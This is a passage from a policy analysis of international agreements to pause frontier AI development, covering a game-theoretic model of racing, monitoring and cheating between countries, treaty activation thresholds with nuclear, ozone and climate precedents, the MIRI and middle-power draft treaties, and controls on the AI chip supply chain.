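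The danger comes from using a capable model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the later danger to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. During a pause, the leader continues its safety research but trains no stronger model.

If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent. If only the leader pauses for twelve months to do safety research and then resumes at full speed, the chance falls to 29 per cent. If both pause for twelve months, it falls to 27 per cent, only two percentage points lower. The follower's participation matters more because it allows a longer pause. The leader has to restart at month 12 if the follower is still advancing. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7 per cent, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3 per cent.

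All of these figures assume that the first country to complete the takeoff ends the danger from the other country's programme too. Gan suggests that it might do so through "a defensive intervention", but the model contains no such step. He also ran the model with both programmes continuing to the end:

| | First arrival ends both dangers | Both programmes run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
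| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The 29 per cent figure therefore holds only if members can make the outsider's programme safe, or stop it, once they have finished their own. If they can't, a year of one-sided restraint hardly changes the outcome. Much of the remaining danger comes from Gan's assumption that the follower's safety research advances at half the leader's normal rate. If the follower also absorbed half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after a one-sided pause would be 47 per cent instead of 94. Members could publish their safety research without an outsider's consent, but could not make the outsider use it.

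A slower takeoff also weakens the case for pausing alone. If the takeoff lasted 36 months at full speed, a one-sided pause of about twelve months would leave the risk at 49 per cent, even if the leader started it at the best time.

The timing of restraint matters when a rival keeps racing. The AI Futures Project would ideally have outside assessors estimate each developer's risk and the government cap it. It expects this to slow development late in the takeoff, when each extra month is most valuable for safety. In Gan's model, a monthly cap on risk reduces the danger from the leader's own programme but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent if the follower is racing, because a late slowdown lets the follower catch up just when its models are most dangerous. A fixed limit on research compute, with 5 per cent of the total for capability research and 25 per cent for safety, spreads the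 delay over the whole period and results in a global risk of 41 per cent. The AI Futures Project accepts that spending more time at lower capability levels may be better if rivals can easily steal or distil the leader's models.

### Why a joint pause becomes harder to keep

When both countries pause, the capability gap stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so research capacity, which rises with the square root of compute, doubles every year. A follower that secretly broke the pause on the first day would catch up in 12 months. If it broke the pause after a year, it would catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years, in 5.7 months.

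The response window is the time a side has to respond usefully to a rival's advance. Gan measures it as the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If inspectors took ten months to discover a breach, the leader could still respond to one that began on the first day of the pause, but it would learn of one that began a year later only after the follower had overtaken it.

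To see whether governments would accept such an agreement, Gan gives each outcome a value. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control of the technology is worth 4, which the two countries divide equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A country that pauses along with its rival therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, and the same method gives the other payoffs:

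| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 each |
| One advances in secret and the other does not respond | 3.2 to the one that advances, 0.6 to the other |
| Both race | 1.0 each |

A country that cheats without being caught gains 0.7 over keeping the pause. If its rival catches it in time, both race and it gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent. Gan treats detection as a random event that becomes likelier with more monitoring and a longer window, and he measures monitoring by the rate at which it would expose a cheating programme:

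monitoring needed = 0.383 ÷ response window in months

The figure 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2 ÷ 1.5. The 2.2 is how much more a country gets from cheating successfully than from racing (3.2 − 1.0), and the 1.5 is how much more it gets from keeping the pause than from racing (2.5 − 1.0).

There is also a limit to what each side will pay. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will spend more than that on monitoring. Gan sets the price at 27 for each unit, which gives a maximum of 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 5.6 findings per 100 months. The monitoring needed reaches this maximum when the window falls to 6.89 months, which he calls the critical window. With no delay in restarting, the figures develop like this:

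| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per 100 months | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.4 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 0.70 |

The agreement can hold until month 18.9 of the planned 36-month pause. Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold until month 31.8. After that, too little of the pause would remain for a cheating country to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring cost twice as much, neither country would agree to begin the pause.

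The agreement would also last longer if the leader could restart faster. It would last until month 14.8 if restarting took one month, and until month 10.9 if it took two. A verified promise that both sides will do the same safety research would extend it to month 25.5, because each side would value a safer pause more and give up more to protect it.

The 18.9-month figure depends heavily on values that Gan chose. He acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the price of 27 is equally illustrative. Deterrence in this sense is also weak protection, because at the minimum level of monitoring a country that did cheat would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent on the first day would require about 19 findings per 100 months, more than three times what the two countries would pay for. Even where the pause can hold, a race remains possible,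 as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Gan's result also depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be. The game uses milder risks than the rest of his model. If he sets the risk at 80 per cent for a race and 2.3 per cent for a joint pause, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to race does not deter the follower. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If he instead starts from a 25 per cent risk at full speed, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause brings little benefit and support for it ends almost at once. Such an agreement needs governments that are worried enough to accept a pause but still willing to race if the other side cheats.

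A secret advance might not succeed strategically either. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits out all 36 months overtakes the leader for a time. But the leader restarts with much better research capacity and still completes the takeoff first, at month 39.6. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use its better models before the leader retakes the lead.

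### When the rivals are nearly equal

The follower in the main example gets most of its progress from the leader. Gan also tries stronger followers that are still six months behind but rely more on their own research:

| Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
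| None | 6.0 | Cannot start |
| None, with compute equal to the leader's | 4.4 | Cannot start |

Deterring the last of these followers takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Cheaper monitoring makes the most difference. Halving its price shortens the critical window to 3.45 months, so even this agreement could begin.

If the two countries have equal capability, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately. No amount of monitoring can prevent that, so an agreement is possible only if being slightly ahead is not decisive. Gan therefore supposes that a cheat needs a lead worth D months of full-speed progress. After t months of the pause, the time available to catch it is:

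response window = 12 × log₂(1 + (2^(D/12) − 1) ÷ 2^(t/12))

Research capacity doubles every 12 months. If a 12-month lead is decisive, the window begins at 12 months and falls to 7.0 months after a year, and the agreement can hold until month 12.4. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement cannot start. If a cheat would have to complete the whole 18-month takeoff, the agreement can hold until month 22.8.

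The agreement would also end sooner if the members had unequal prospects in a race. If the leader expected to hold 55 per cent of the control afterwards, the follower would gain less from pausing and be more tempted to cheat, and the agreement would last until month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it would last less than three months. A leader that expects to win a race might therefore have to offer the follower something extra to keep it in the agreement.

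### An outsider that advances openly

The monitoring game models a member that secretly breaks its promise to pause. A state that never joined can train openly, so members do not need inspectors to find out that it is advancing, and discovery does not deter it because it has no promise to break. Members can hold back for as long as the outsider needs to catch up, minus the time they need to restart. In Gan's example that is at most twelve months, and the outsider begins closing the gap on the day the members halt.

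Members need a good estimate of how far the outsider has got, since a state can admit to having a programme while hiding its best models. Assuming that diffusion still supplied 80 per cent of the outsider's progress, members who believed it was six months behind when it was really three could hold back for about six months instead of twelve. When a member withdraws, a notice period at least warns the others.

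The calculation also assumes that the members are ahead. A coalition without the United States would have no lead to use up, at least for now.

### How far behind the followers are now

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one capability index. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. Gan's assumption of six months is close to the average, but the gap has varied too much for a treaty to rely on that figure.

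Other measurements differ. In April 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind, according to the Russian business site Inc. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese models were 3 per cent behind on benchmark scores, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The comparison used LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. But a small gap in scores may still take months to close if the last few points are the hardest.

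The gap may have widened since. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 trails Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. It reports that tighter rules on renting chips abroad and better defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, set a minimum for what an outsider can use. Epoch AI found in another analysis that these models were about four months behind the best closed models on average in the first months of 2026. A state with no leading developer of its own could start from that level but would need chips and researchers to go further.

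These are all estimates of the lead, and nobody can observe the catch-up time until a leader halts. If diffusion supplies 80 per cent of a follower's progress, Gan's simple formula makes the catch-up time about twice the lead, so a four-month lead gives eight months and a seven-month lead gives 14. A larger lead does not always lengthen the catch-up time proportionally. If better security widened the lead to nine months but cut diffusion's share to 50 per cent, the catch-up time would be about 12.5 months, barely more than in Gan's main example.

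Reducing diffusion still helps. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion, with the follower's own research and the initial gap unchanged, raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. The leader can then pause for longer, which lowers the risk from 29 to 18 per cent. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity instead, as chip controls might do, raises the catch-up time to 13.3 months and lowers the risk to 24 per cent.

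A longer lead would not necessarily persuade the United States to slow down. Amodei has written that the lead over China limits how far democracies can pace themselves. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who researches Chinese AI policy at the institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks a general fear of losing to China matters more than the measured gap. If so, better estimates of catch-up time will have limited influence on whether members are willing to hold back.

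### Plan A and its five-year pause

Gan sets out to test Plan A, a proposal the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is meant to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In Gan's summary, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They declare their compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train only in audited facilities, and AI research becomes transparent. In 2035 the two countries pause frontier development at the level of top human experts, then restart it in 2040.

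Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, presents Plan A as a proposal, not a prediction, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a long interview with him. The plan would begin with the United States and China and then bring in other states that have major AI programmes or supply chips, so it depends on both leading states joining at the outset.

A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example, but the two are not directly comparable. Gan's countries pause at the start of the takeoff, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, while Plan A's pause comes near the end, when research may move much faster. Gan's example also covers a pause of only 36 months, and he warns that its dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last.

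The problem of growing compute does carry over. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because the countries keep adding chips. If they agreed to stop, the follower's catch-up time would stay at twelve months throughout the pause, although in practice better algorithms could still shorten it. Plan A also includes what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", to guard against the very fast race that Aarne and Petrie thought could follow an agreement's collapse.

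Hidden chips are a further difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, includes an estimate that 98.5 per cent of existing chips can be traced. The remaining 1.5 per cent could matter, because Gan's follower does its own research with the equivalent of only 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute and gets the rest of its progress from diffusion. Plan A's open research would make some of that diffusion easier. A hidden project of this size could not match the leader's full speed, but it could gain on a leader that had halted.

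If China stayed out of an agreement, the AI Futures Project would still have the United States slow its domestic AI development, then speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It says the American lead might last because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil and American companies could use the time to protect their models from theft. It also hopes China might follow the example. But it expects restraint by the United States alone to gain about a year at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

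## Who must join before the obligations begin

Plan A needs both the United States and China from the start. Other agreements could begin with fewer states, and their drafters must decide how many. A treaty's activation threshold is the participation it must reach before its obligations begin. Until then, a state gives up little by ratifying, because it has promised to act only once enough others have promised too.

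States that join early want obligations to begin only once enough others have joined. In Barrett's ten-state example, restraint benefits participants only if at least four states take part, so a treaty that bound states from the first ratification would leave the first three worse off. If obligations begin at the fourth ratification instead, those states lose nothing by ratifying early.

A threshold of ten, which would require every state to join before any of them gained anything, has the same weakness as the threats that Barrett's states ignore. If one state refused, the other nine would still gain by going ahead, so they would have good reason to drop the threshold or sign a second treaty. A state that expects this will stay out. If the nine do keep to the threshold, any single refusal blocks everyone.

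When a treaty sets its threshold as a share of some total, a simple rule shows who can block it:

a state can block alone if its share > 100% − threshold

With a two-thirds threshold, for instance, only a state with more than a third of the total can at first keep the agreement from taking effect by itself. But each refusal reduces the share that can still stay out, so smaller states can gain a veto later.

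Thresholds count ratifications, which often lag behind signatures. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University notes that 25 of the Arms Trade Treaty's 143 signatories have yet to ratify it. The centre, which keeps a database of 128 arms control agreements, thinks domestic politics is the main constraint, since someone at home must be willing to bear the burden of keeping an agreement.

### The test-ban treaty and its list of 44 states

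The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and 71 states signed it that day. It will enter into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the body preparing for the treaty's operation. Those 44 states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The treaty also could not enter into force until at least two years after it opened for signature, to allow time to set up the new organization, according to FAS's *Article XIV*.

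Thirty years later, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. A conference declaration on the website of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan lists 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, but only 35 of the 44 states that must ratify have done so. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* lists the missing nine. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia remains a signatory but revoked its ratification in 2023. A state can therefore take back its ratification while others are still waiting for the treaty to enter into force.

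Requiring ratification by a long list of states can block an agreement even when most of them are willing. If each of 44 states independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 doing so would be only about 10 per cent. At 98 per cent each, it would be 41 per cent. In practice, states' decisions are linked. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported around 2010 that some holdouts had tied their ratification to that of the United States, and an expert it quoted in another article expected China to ratify if the United States did. One state's ratification might therefore bring several more, and its refusal can delay them.

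The ratifying states cannot waive the list. They can meet to discuss how to speed up ratification, and had held 14 such conferences by the end of 2025.

The treaty has had some effect even though it is not in force. A preparatory commission began work in November 1996, and by the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of the 321 planned monitoring stations. Members cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force, but the stations already monitor for explosions. Between 1999 and 2025, only North Korea announced any nuclear tests. This restraint also weakens the pressure on the nine to ratify, because they already enjoy most of the treaty's benefits.

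### The Montreal Protocol and a share of consumption

States signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals on 16 September 1987, and it came into force about 15 months later, on 1 January 1989, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the protocol needed at least eleven ratifications, from states or regional organizations that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. If they had not met these conditions by 1 January 1989, it would have come into force 90 days after they did.

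This rule did not name any state that had to ratify. A state with less than a third of consumption could not block the protocol alone, and eleven ratifications were enough because a few industrial economies used most of the chemicals. The base year was already over when states signed, so none could change its share by adjusting its output afterwards.

By Barrett's account, the industrial countries would have banned these chemicals anyway, so the rule was only part of the reason for the speed. A two-thirds threshold would have achieved little if the largest consumers had refused to join.

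### The Kyoto Protocol and Russia's veto

The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, adopted in December 1997, required both a minimum number of states and a minimum share of emissions before it could take effect. Article 25 required ratification by 55 parties to the UN climate convention, including industrialized states that together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The protocol would take effect 90 days after both conditions were met.

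The United States accounted for 36.1 per cent of those emissions, less than the 45 per cent it needed to block the protocol alone. When the Bush administration rejected the protocol in March 2001, the remaining states had 63.9 per cent, enough to bring it into force. But they could spare only 8.9 points, and Russia had 17.4 per cent, so the American refusal gave Russia a veto. Australia, with 2.1 per cent, also declined to ratify in June 2002, which cut the margin to 6.8 points. Japan and Germany each had a larger share than that, but both had just ratified.

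Russia gained from this position. In the 2001 negotiations it won an increase in the credit it could claim for its forests, from 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004 the European Union concluded its talks with Russia on Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said this would help the protocol's prospects in Russia. Russia ratified the protocol on 18 November, and it entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

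Iceland's ratification met the Kyoto Protocol's 55-state condition in May 2002, but the emissions condition delayed the protocol for almost three more years. When it took effect, it did not bind the United States, the largest emitter among industrialized countries, and it set no limits for developing countries, including China. The two conditions allowed the agreement to take effect without the United States, but only after concessions to Russia and with much narrower coverage.

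### The MIRI draft starts with the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. Its draft treaty of November 2025 would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. MIRI's *Summary* describes the draft as a bilateral agreement that other states would join later.

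An Executive Council, initially consisting only of the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus, and a technical body under it would do the daily work. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and report those above 10²² in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve each reported run. Other articles would put large groups of chips under supervision, restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, provide for inspections and allow action against states that try to build superintelligence. The last articles cover revision and withdrawal.

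None of the draft agreement's fifteen articles, as MIRI summarizes them, says which or how many states must join before the obligations begin. In practice, both the United States and China must join, because the Executive Council cannot act without either of them. Getting two states to join is far easier than getting the 44 whose ratification the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires. If each had an independent 95 per cent chance of joining, the chance of getting both would be about 90 per cent. The real chances are much lower for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and their positions in late 2026 show little sign of change.

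MIRI expects the two leaders to draw in nearly everyone else. Members would get supervised access to computing power and safe AI applications, while outsiders would lose access to advanced chips and might face trade penalties. The Council's members would fund the regular budget, and MIRI argues that the founders' early work on monitoring would make it cheaper for smaller countries to join later. MIRI considers it vital to bring in every state that already holds many advanced chips. China would not accept Taiwan, which makes most of these chips, as a member state. The draft therefore suggests copying the arrangement for nuclear weapons, under which Taiwan accepts inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

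The draft estimates that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer might catch up in a couple of years. Two members are enough to begin, but on this estimate they would have about that long to recruit or restrain the rest.

MIRI's *The Coalition* looks for precedents in military alliances between rivals that faced a common threat. The comparison suits an agreement between governments that distrust each other. But the alliance between the Soviet Union and the Western powers in the Second World War held only while they had a common enemy. The draft agreement likewise depends on a shared threat, so Washington and Beijing would both have to see superintelligence as a common enemy for decades.

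### The middle-power proposal starts without either

Another draft treaty is meant for middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic weight but no serious chance of winning a race to superintelligence. It assumes that neither superpower will cooperate at first. Members would adopt rules on training and verification like those in the MIRI draft. The agreement would also give them ways to pressure outsiders into adopting the rules, from trade restrictions that tighten as an outsider's research becomes more dangerous to a claimed right of self-defence in extreme cases.

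The agreement's obligations begin only once its signatories represent at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population, so no small group has to confront a superpower alone. Its drafters chose 20 per cent because they considered it large enough to put pressure on a superpower but reachable without a superpower joining.

According to International Monetary Fund figures for 2025, the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have about 30 per cent of world GDP. They easily pass the economic test but fail the population test, because they have only about 9 per cent of the world's people. India would raise that share to 27 per cent. Without India, they could reach about 21 per cent by recruiting Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. To pass the population test, the rich democracies therefore have to win over large developing countries. An opponent could block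 the first of these coalitions just by persuading India to stay out.

The drafters expect the agreement to grow through trade. Each new member enlarges the market that outsiders lose, which makes joining more attractive to the next state. Eventually, they argue, the superpowers would stop racing and join. Each could badly damage the other by joining first, because the one left outside would face the rest of the world alone.

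### Whether the superpowers would switch

The economic part of this argument is sound but incomplete. If every state except the United States and China joined, the coalition would have about 57 per cent of world GDP. That share would rise to 74 per cent if China then joined, leaving only the United States outside, or to 83 per cent if the United States joined and China did not. No modern economy could easily replace trade on that scale.

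Forming the coalition is difficult because a superpower can put pressure on a single member before the whole coalition confronts it. It can threaten that member with tariffs, the loss of military protection or the end of chip supplies, and offer it better terms for leaving. Critics have raised this objection, and the proposal's drafters accept that their first version did not address it. They suggest heavy penalties for members that defect, and count on governments that understand the danger to resist.

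Another proposal is for members to impose penalties together, so that retaliation falls on all of them. But a superpower can single out the member most dependent on it. The others then have to decide whether to share that member's losses, and each member that leaves makes the next one easier to pressure.

Recent experience supports the critics. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that Japan, South Korea and the EU are among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. The EU joined in late June 2026 despite France's initial opposition. Brookings sees alignment with the United States as the default for middle powers that have no framework of their own. Japan, South Korea and India also signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. So most of the rich democracies in the example above already belong to an American-led arrangement, and would have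 to threaten the United States with sanctions.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, instead advises middle powers to help the United States and use its need for allies against China as leverage. This would probably harm them less than a confrontation would, but it would strengthen one side of the race that the other proposal is meant to stop.

Middle powers can organize without the superpowers. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* compiles a database of agreements through which they work around the United States and China. But working around a superpower is much easier for a government than trying to coerce one, so these agreements are only weak evidence that a sanctions coalition would hold.

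Even a coalition that survived the pressure might not get a superpower to join, because the first to join would have to stop racing before the other did. If the United States joined first, the sanctions would have to change China's policy before China caught up, which would take about twelve months in Gan's example. If China joined first, it would give up its chance of catching up while the United States kept going. The drafters concede that even complete economic isolation may not stop a superpower that believes superintelligence is close.

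A second activation threshold could reduce this risk. A superpower could join and apply the trade measures at once, but its own compute limit would begin only when the other superpower joined. It could therefore put pressure on its rival without giving up its lead. But other members might object to an agreement that let the most dangerous programmes continue.

### A threshold by GDP or by compute

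The two drafts leave open how to set a threshold by compute, the activity that a limit would regulate. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI supercomputers attributed about 75 per cent of their capacity to the United States and 15 per cent to China, leaving 10 per cent for everyone else. The survey covered only part of the world's chips, so these shares are rough. Suppose one treaty begins at 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population, and another begins at 50 per cent of compute:

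| Members | GDP | Population | Compute | Does the GDP and population treaty begin? | Does the compute treaty begin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states except the US and China | 57% | 79% | 10% | Yes | No |
| All states except the US | 74% | 96% | 25% | Yes | No |
| All states except China | 83% | 83% | 85% | Yes | Yes |
| US and China only | 43% | 21% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| US only | 26% | 4% | 75% | No | Yes |

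If every state except the United States joins, the first treaty takes effect but the second does not. The first treaty would then cover nearly all of the world's people but only a quarter of its compute. If every state except China joins, both treaties take effect. If the compute threshold were 90 per cent instead, China could block the second treaty by refusing to join.

Under the blocking rule, the United States can stop a treaty from taking effect by staying out if the compute threshold is above 25 per cent, while China can do so only if it is above 85 per cent. The last row of the table shows that a treaty that counted only compute could take effect with a single member. It would therefore also need a minimum number of member states, as the Montreal Protocol had.

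The middle-power proposal is mainly meant to put pressure on outsiders, and GDP is a reasonable measure of how much pressure members can apply. It is a poor measure of how much dangerous training members can stop. Countries' shares also depend on whether GDP is adjusted for local prices, which raises China's share of world GDP to about 20 per cent and lowers the American share to about 15. If the threshold were based on compute, drafters would have to decide whether an American company's data centre in Malaysia counts towards the United States or Malaysia.

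Shares of compute also change much faster than the ozone treaty's consumption figures would have. Suppose members hold 85 per cent and double their compute in a year, while outsiders quadruple theirs. The members' share falls to 74 per cent. If the threshold were 80 per cent, a ratification that would have brought the treaty into force could be insufficient a year later. Using a fixed base year avoids this, but the figures might soon be out of date. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty already in force stays in force even if membership later drops below the original threshold, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

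Compute, too, is an incomplete measure of danger. In Gan's model, the follower needs so little compute to catch a halted leader that members could hold 98 per cent of the two countries' compute and still be exposed. A compute threshold therefore needs a further condition, for example that no outsider is close enough to overtake the members before they can respond.

### Obligations that begin in stages

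An agreement need not have only one threshold. It can begin with reports and shared research, which are useful with few members, and leave a compute limit until more states have joined. With the rough shares above, drafters might set three stages:

| Obligation | Begins when | Who is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research on verification, and reports of large runs | Any two states join | Any two |
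| Inspection of members' data centres | Members hold 50% of compute | The US and at least one other state |
| A limit on training runs | Members hold 90% of compute | Both the US and China |

A coalition of middle powers would reach only the first stage, but it could develop inspection methods and decide what a report contains. If the United States joined, inspections would begin. China could still veto the limit, but not the preparation for it.

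MIRI describes a similar sequence as one possible path, not a recommendation. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as starting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips and studying verification. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential reports every year and notify each other of major training runs. Next they would test ways of verifying how chips are used and negotiate limits. The full treaty would be the fourth step, followed by years of safety research and finally the careful development of superintelligence. MIRI does not tie any of these steps to a share of compute.

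The test-ban treaty shows that preparation can advance a long way before the main obligations begin, and that those obligations may never begin. A government that dislikes the limit can take part in the research and reporting, learn about the others' programmes and then refuse to be bound.

The rule for moving between phases determines how easily one state can block the next phase. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a phased agreement that advances when all signatories agree. If unanimity seems unlikely, it suggests naming a smaller group whose agreement is enough. This would remove the vetoes of minor members but keep those of the states in the group.

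Under the Montreal Protocol, parties that wanted to stop a scheduled cut had to win a vote. The first stage, a freeze on consumption at the 1986 level, began in the seventh month after entry into force, according to the treaty text from the FCDO (1990), Britain's foreign ministry. The later cut to 50 per cent would follow automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, accounting for at least two-thirds of the parties' total consumption, decided otherwise, according to *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), so one reluctant member could not prevent it. An AI agreement with the same rule would be harder to stall, but a cautious government might refuse to join if it could not stop the later limits.

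Introducing obligations in stages also takes time. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, if members spent three years on research and inspections before limiting compute, developers could then train an equally capable model with one twenty-seventh of the compute. The limit would have to start at one twenty-seventh of the original level to prevent the same models from being trained.

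## Controlling the chips an outsider would need

A coalition may be able to deny an outsider the chips for a large training run, even though it cannot order the outsider to stop training. A few companies in a few countries dominate most steps in making an advanced AI chip, so members that control one of those steps can refuse to supply outsiders. This does little about chips an outsider already has, and it works badly against an outsider that is itself a major supplier.

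### From the lithography machine to the rented chip

A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, uses light to print circuits on silicon wafers. For the finest circuits it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working. Nvidia designs most of these processors, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes almost all of them in only a couple of plants, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team. Data centre operators install thousands of chips together and use them or rent them out over the internet.

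| Step | Main suppliers | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Design and design software | Nvidia, Synopsys, Cadence | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
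| Data centres and cloud rental | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others | Mainly the United States, then China |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this supply chain with the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Each step also depends on the others, so one government can sometimes stop new production by itself. For example, a foundry can't make the newest processors without ASML's machines, and a processor is of little use without memory.

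### What an agreement can require

The MIRI draft treaty would put almost all of its members' chips under supervision. Articles V to VII require each member to gather its chips into registered sites, called covered chip clusters, where inspectors check how the chips are used. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside such a site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that drafters often use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would also track newly made chips to keep smugglers from diverting them, and would not sell chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders. Supervising the clusters would prevent outsiders from training on members' chips over the internet.

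Belfield's proposal would let frontier training continue under regulation. Each state would require its developers to give notice of frontier training runs, protect their models from theft, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. An International AI Agency would certify states whose rules met a common standard. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only certified states could import the most advanced chips. Belfield would introduce the agreement in phases, beginning with a unique identity for each chip and a central register. Later phases would add random audits and records of each change of owner, then security features on the chips.

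A state would sacrifice less by joining Belfield's agreement than by joining MIRI's, because it would not have to give up frontier AI. But a certified state could still train a dangerous model if its own regulator misjudged the risk. The import rule also would not constrain a state that makes its own chips. The United States designs most AI chips but buys most of them from Taiwan, so the rule could affect the country only if Taiwan were willing to enforce it.

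Both agreements promise members access to computing power, so their licensing would have to be quick. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a March 2026 survey of semiconductor and information technology companies in which 56 per cent said that American export licences took more than 180 days on average. A member that waited half a year for chips might see little advantage in having joined.

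### How many chips a run needs

The hardware formula for counting a run's FLOP can be turned round to give its length:

days = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip × 86,400)

There are 86,400 seconds in a day. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and at 40 per cent of that it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. Ten thousand H100s therefore finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, and a thousand need about 290:

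| H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

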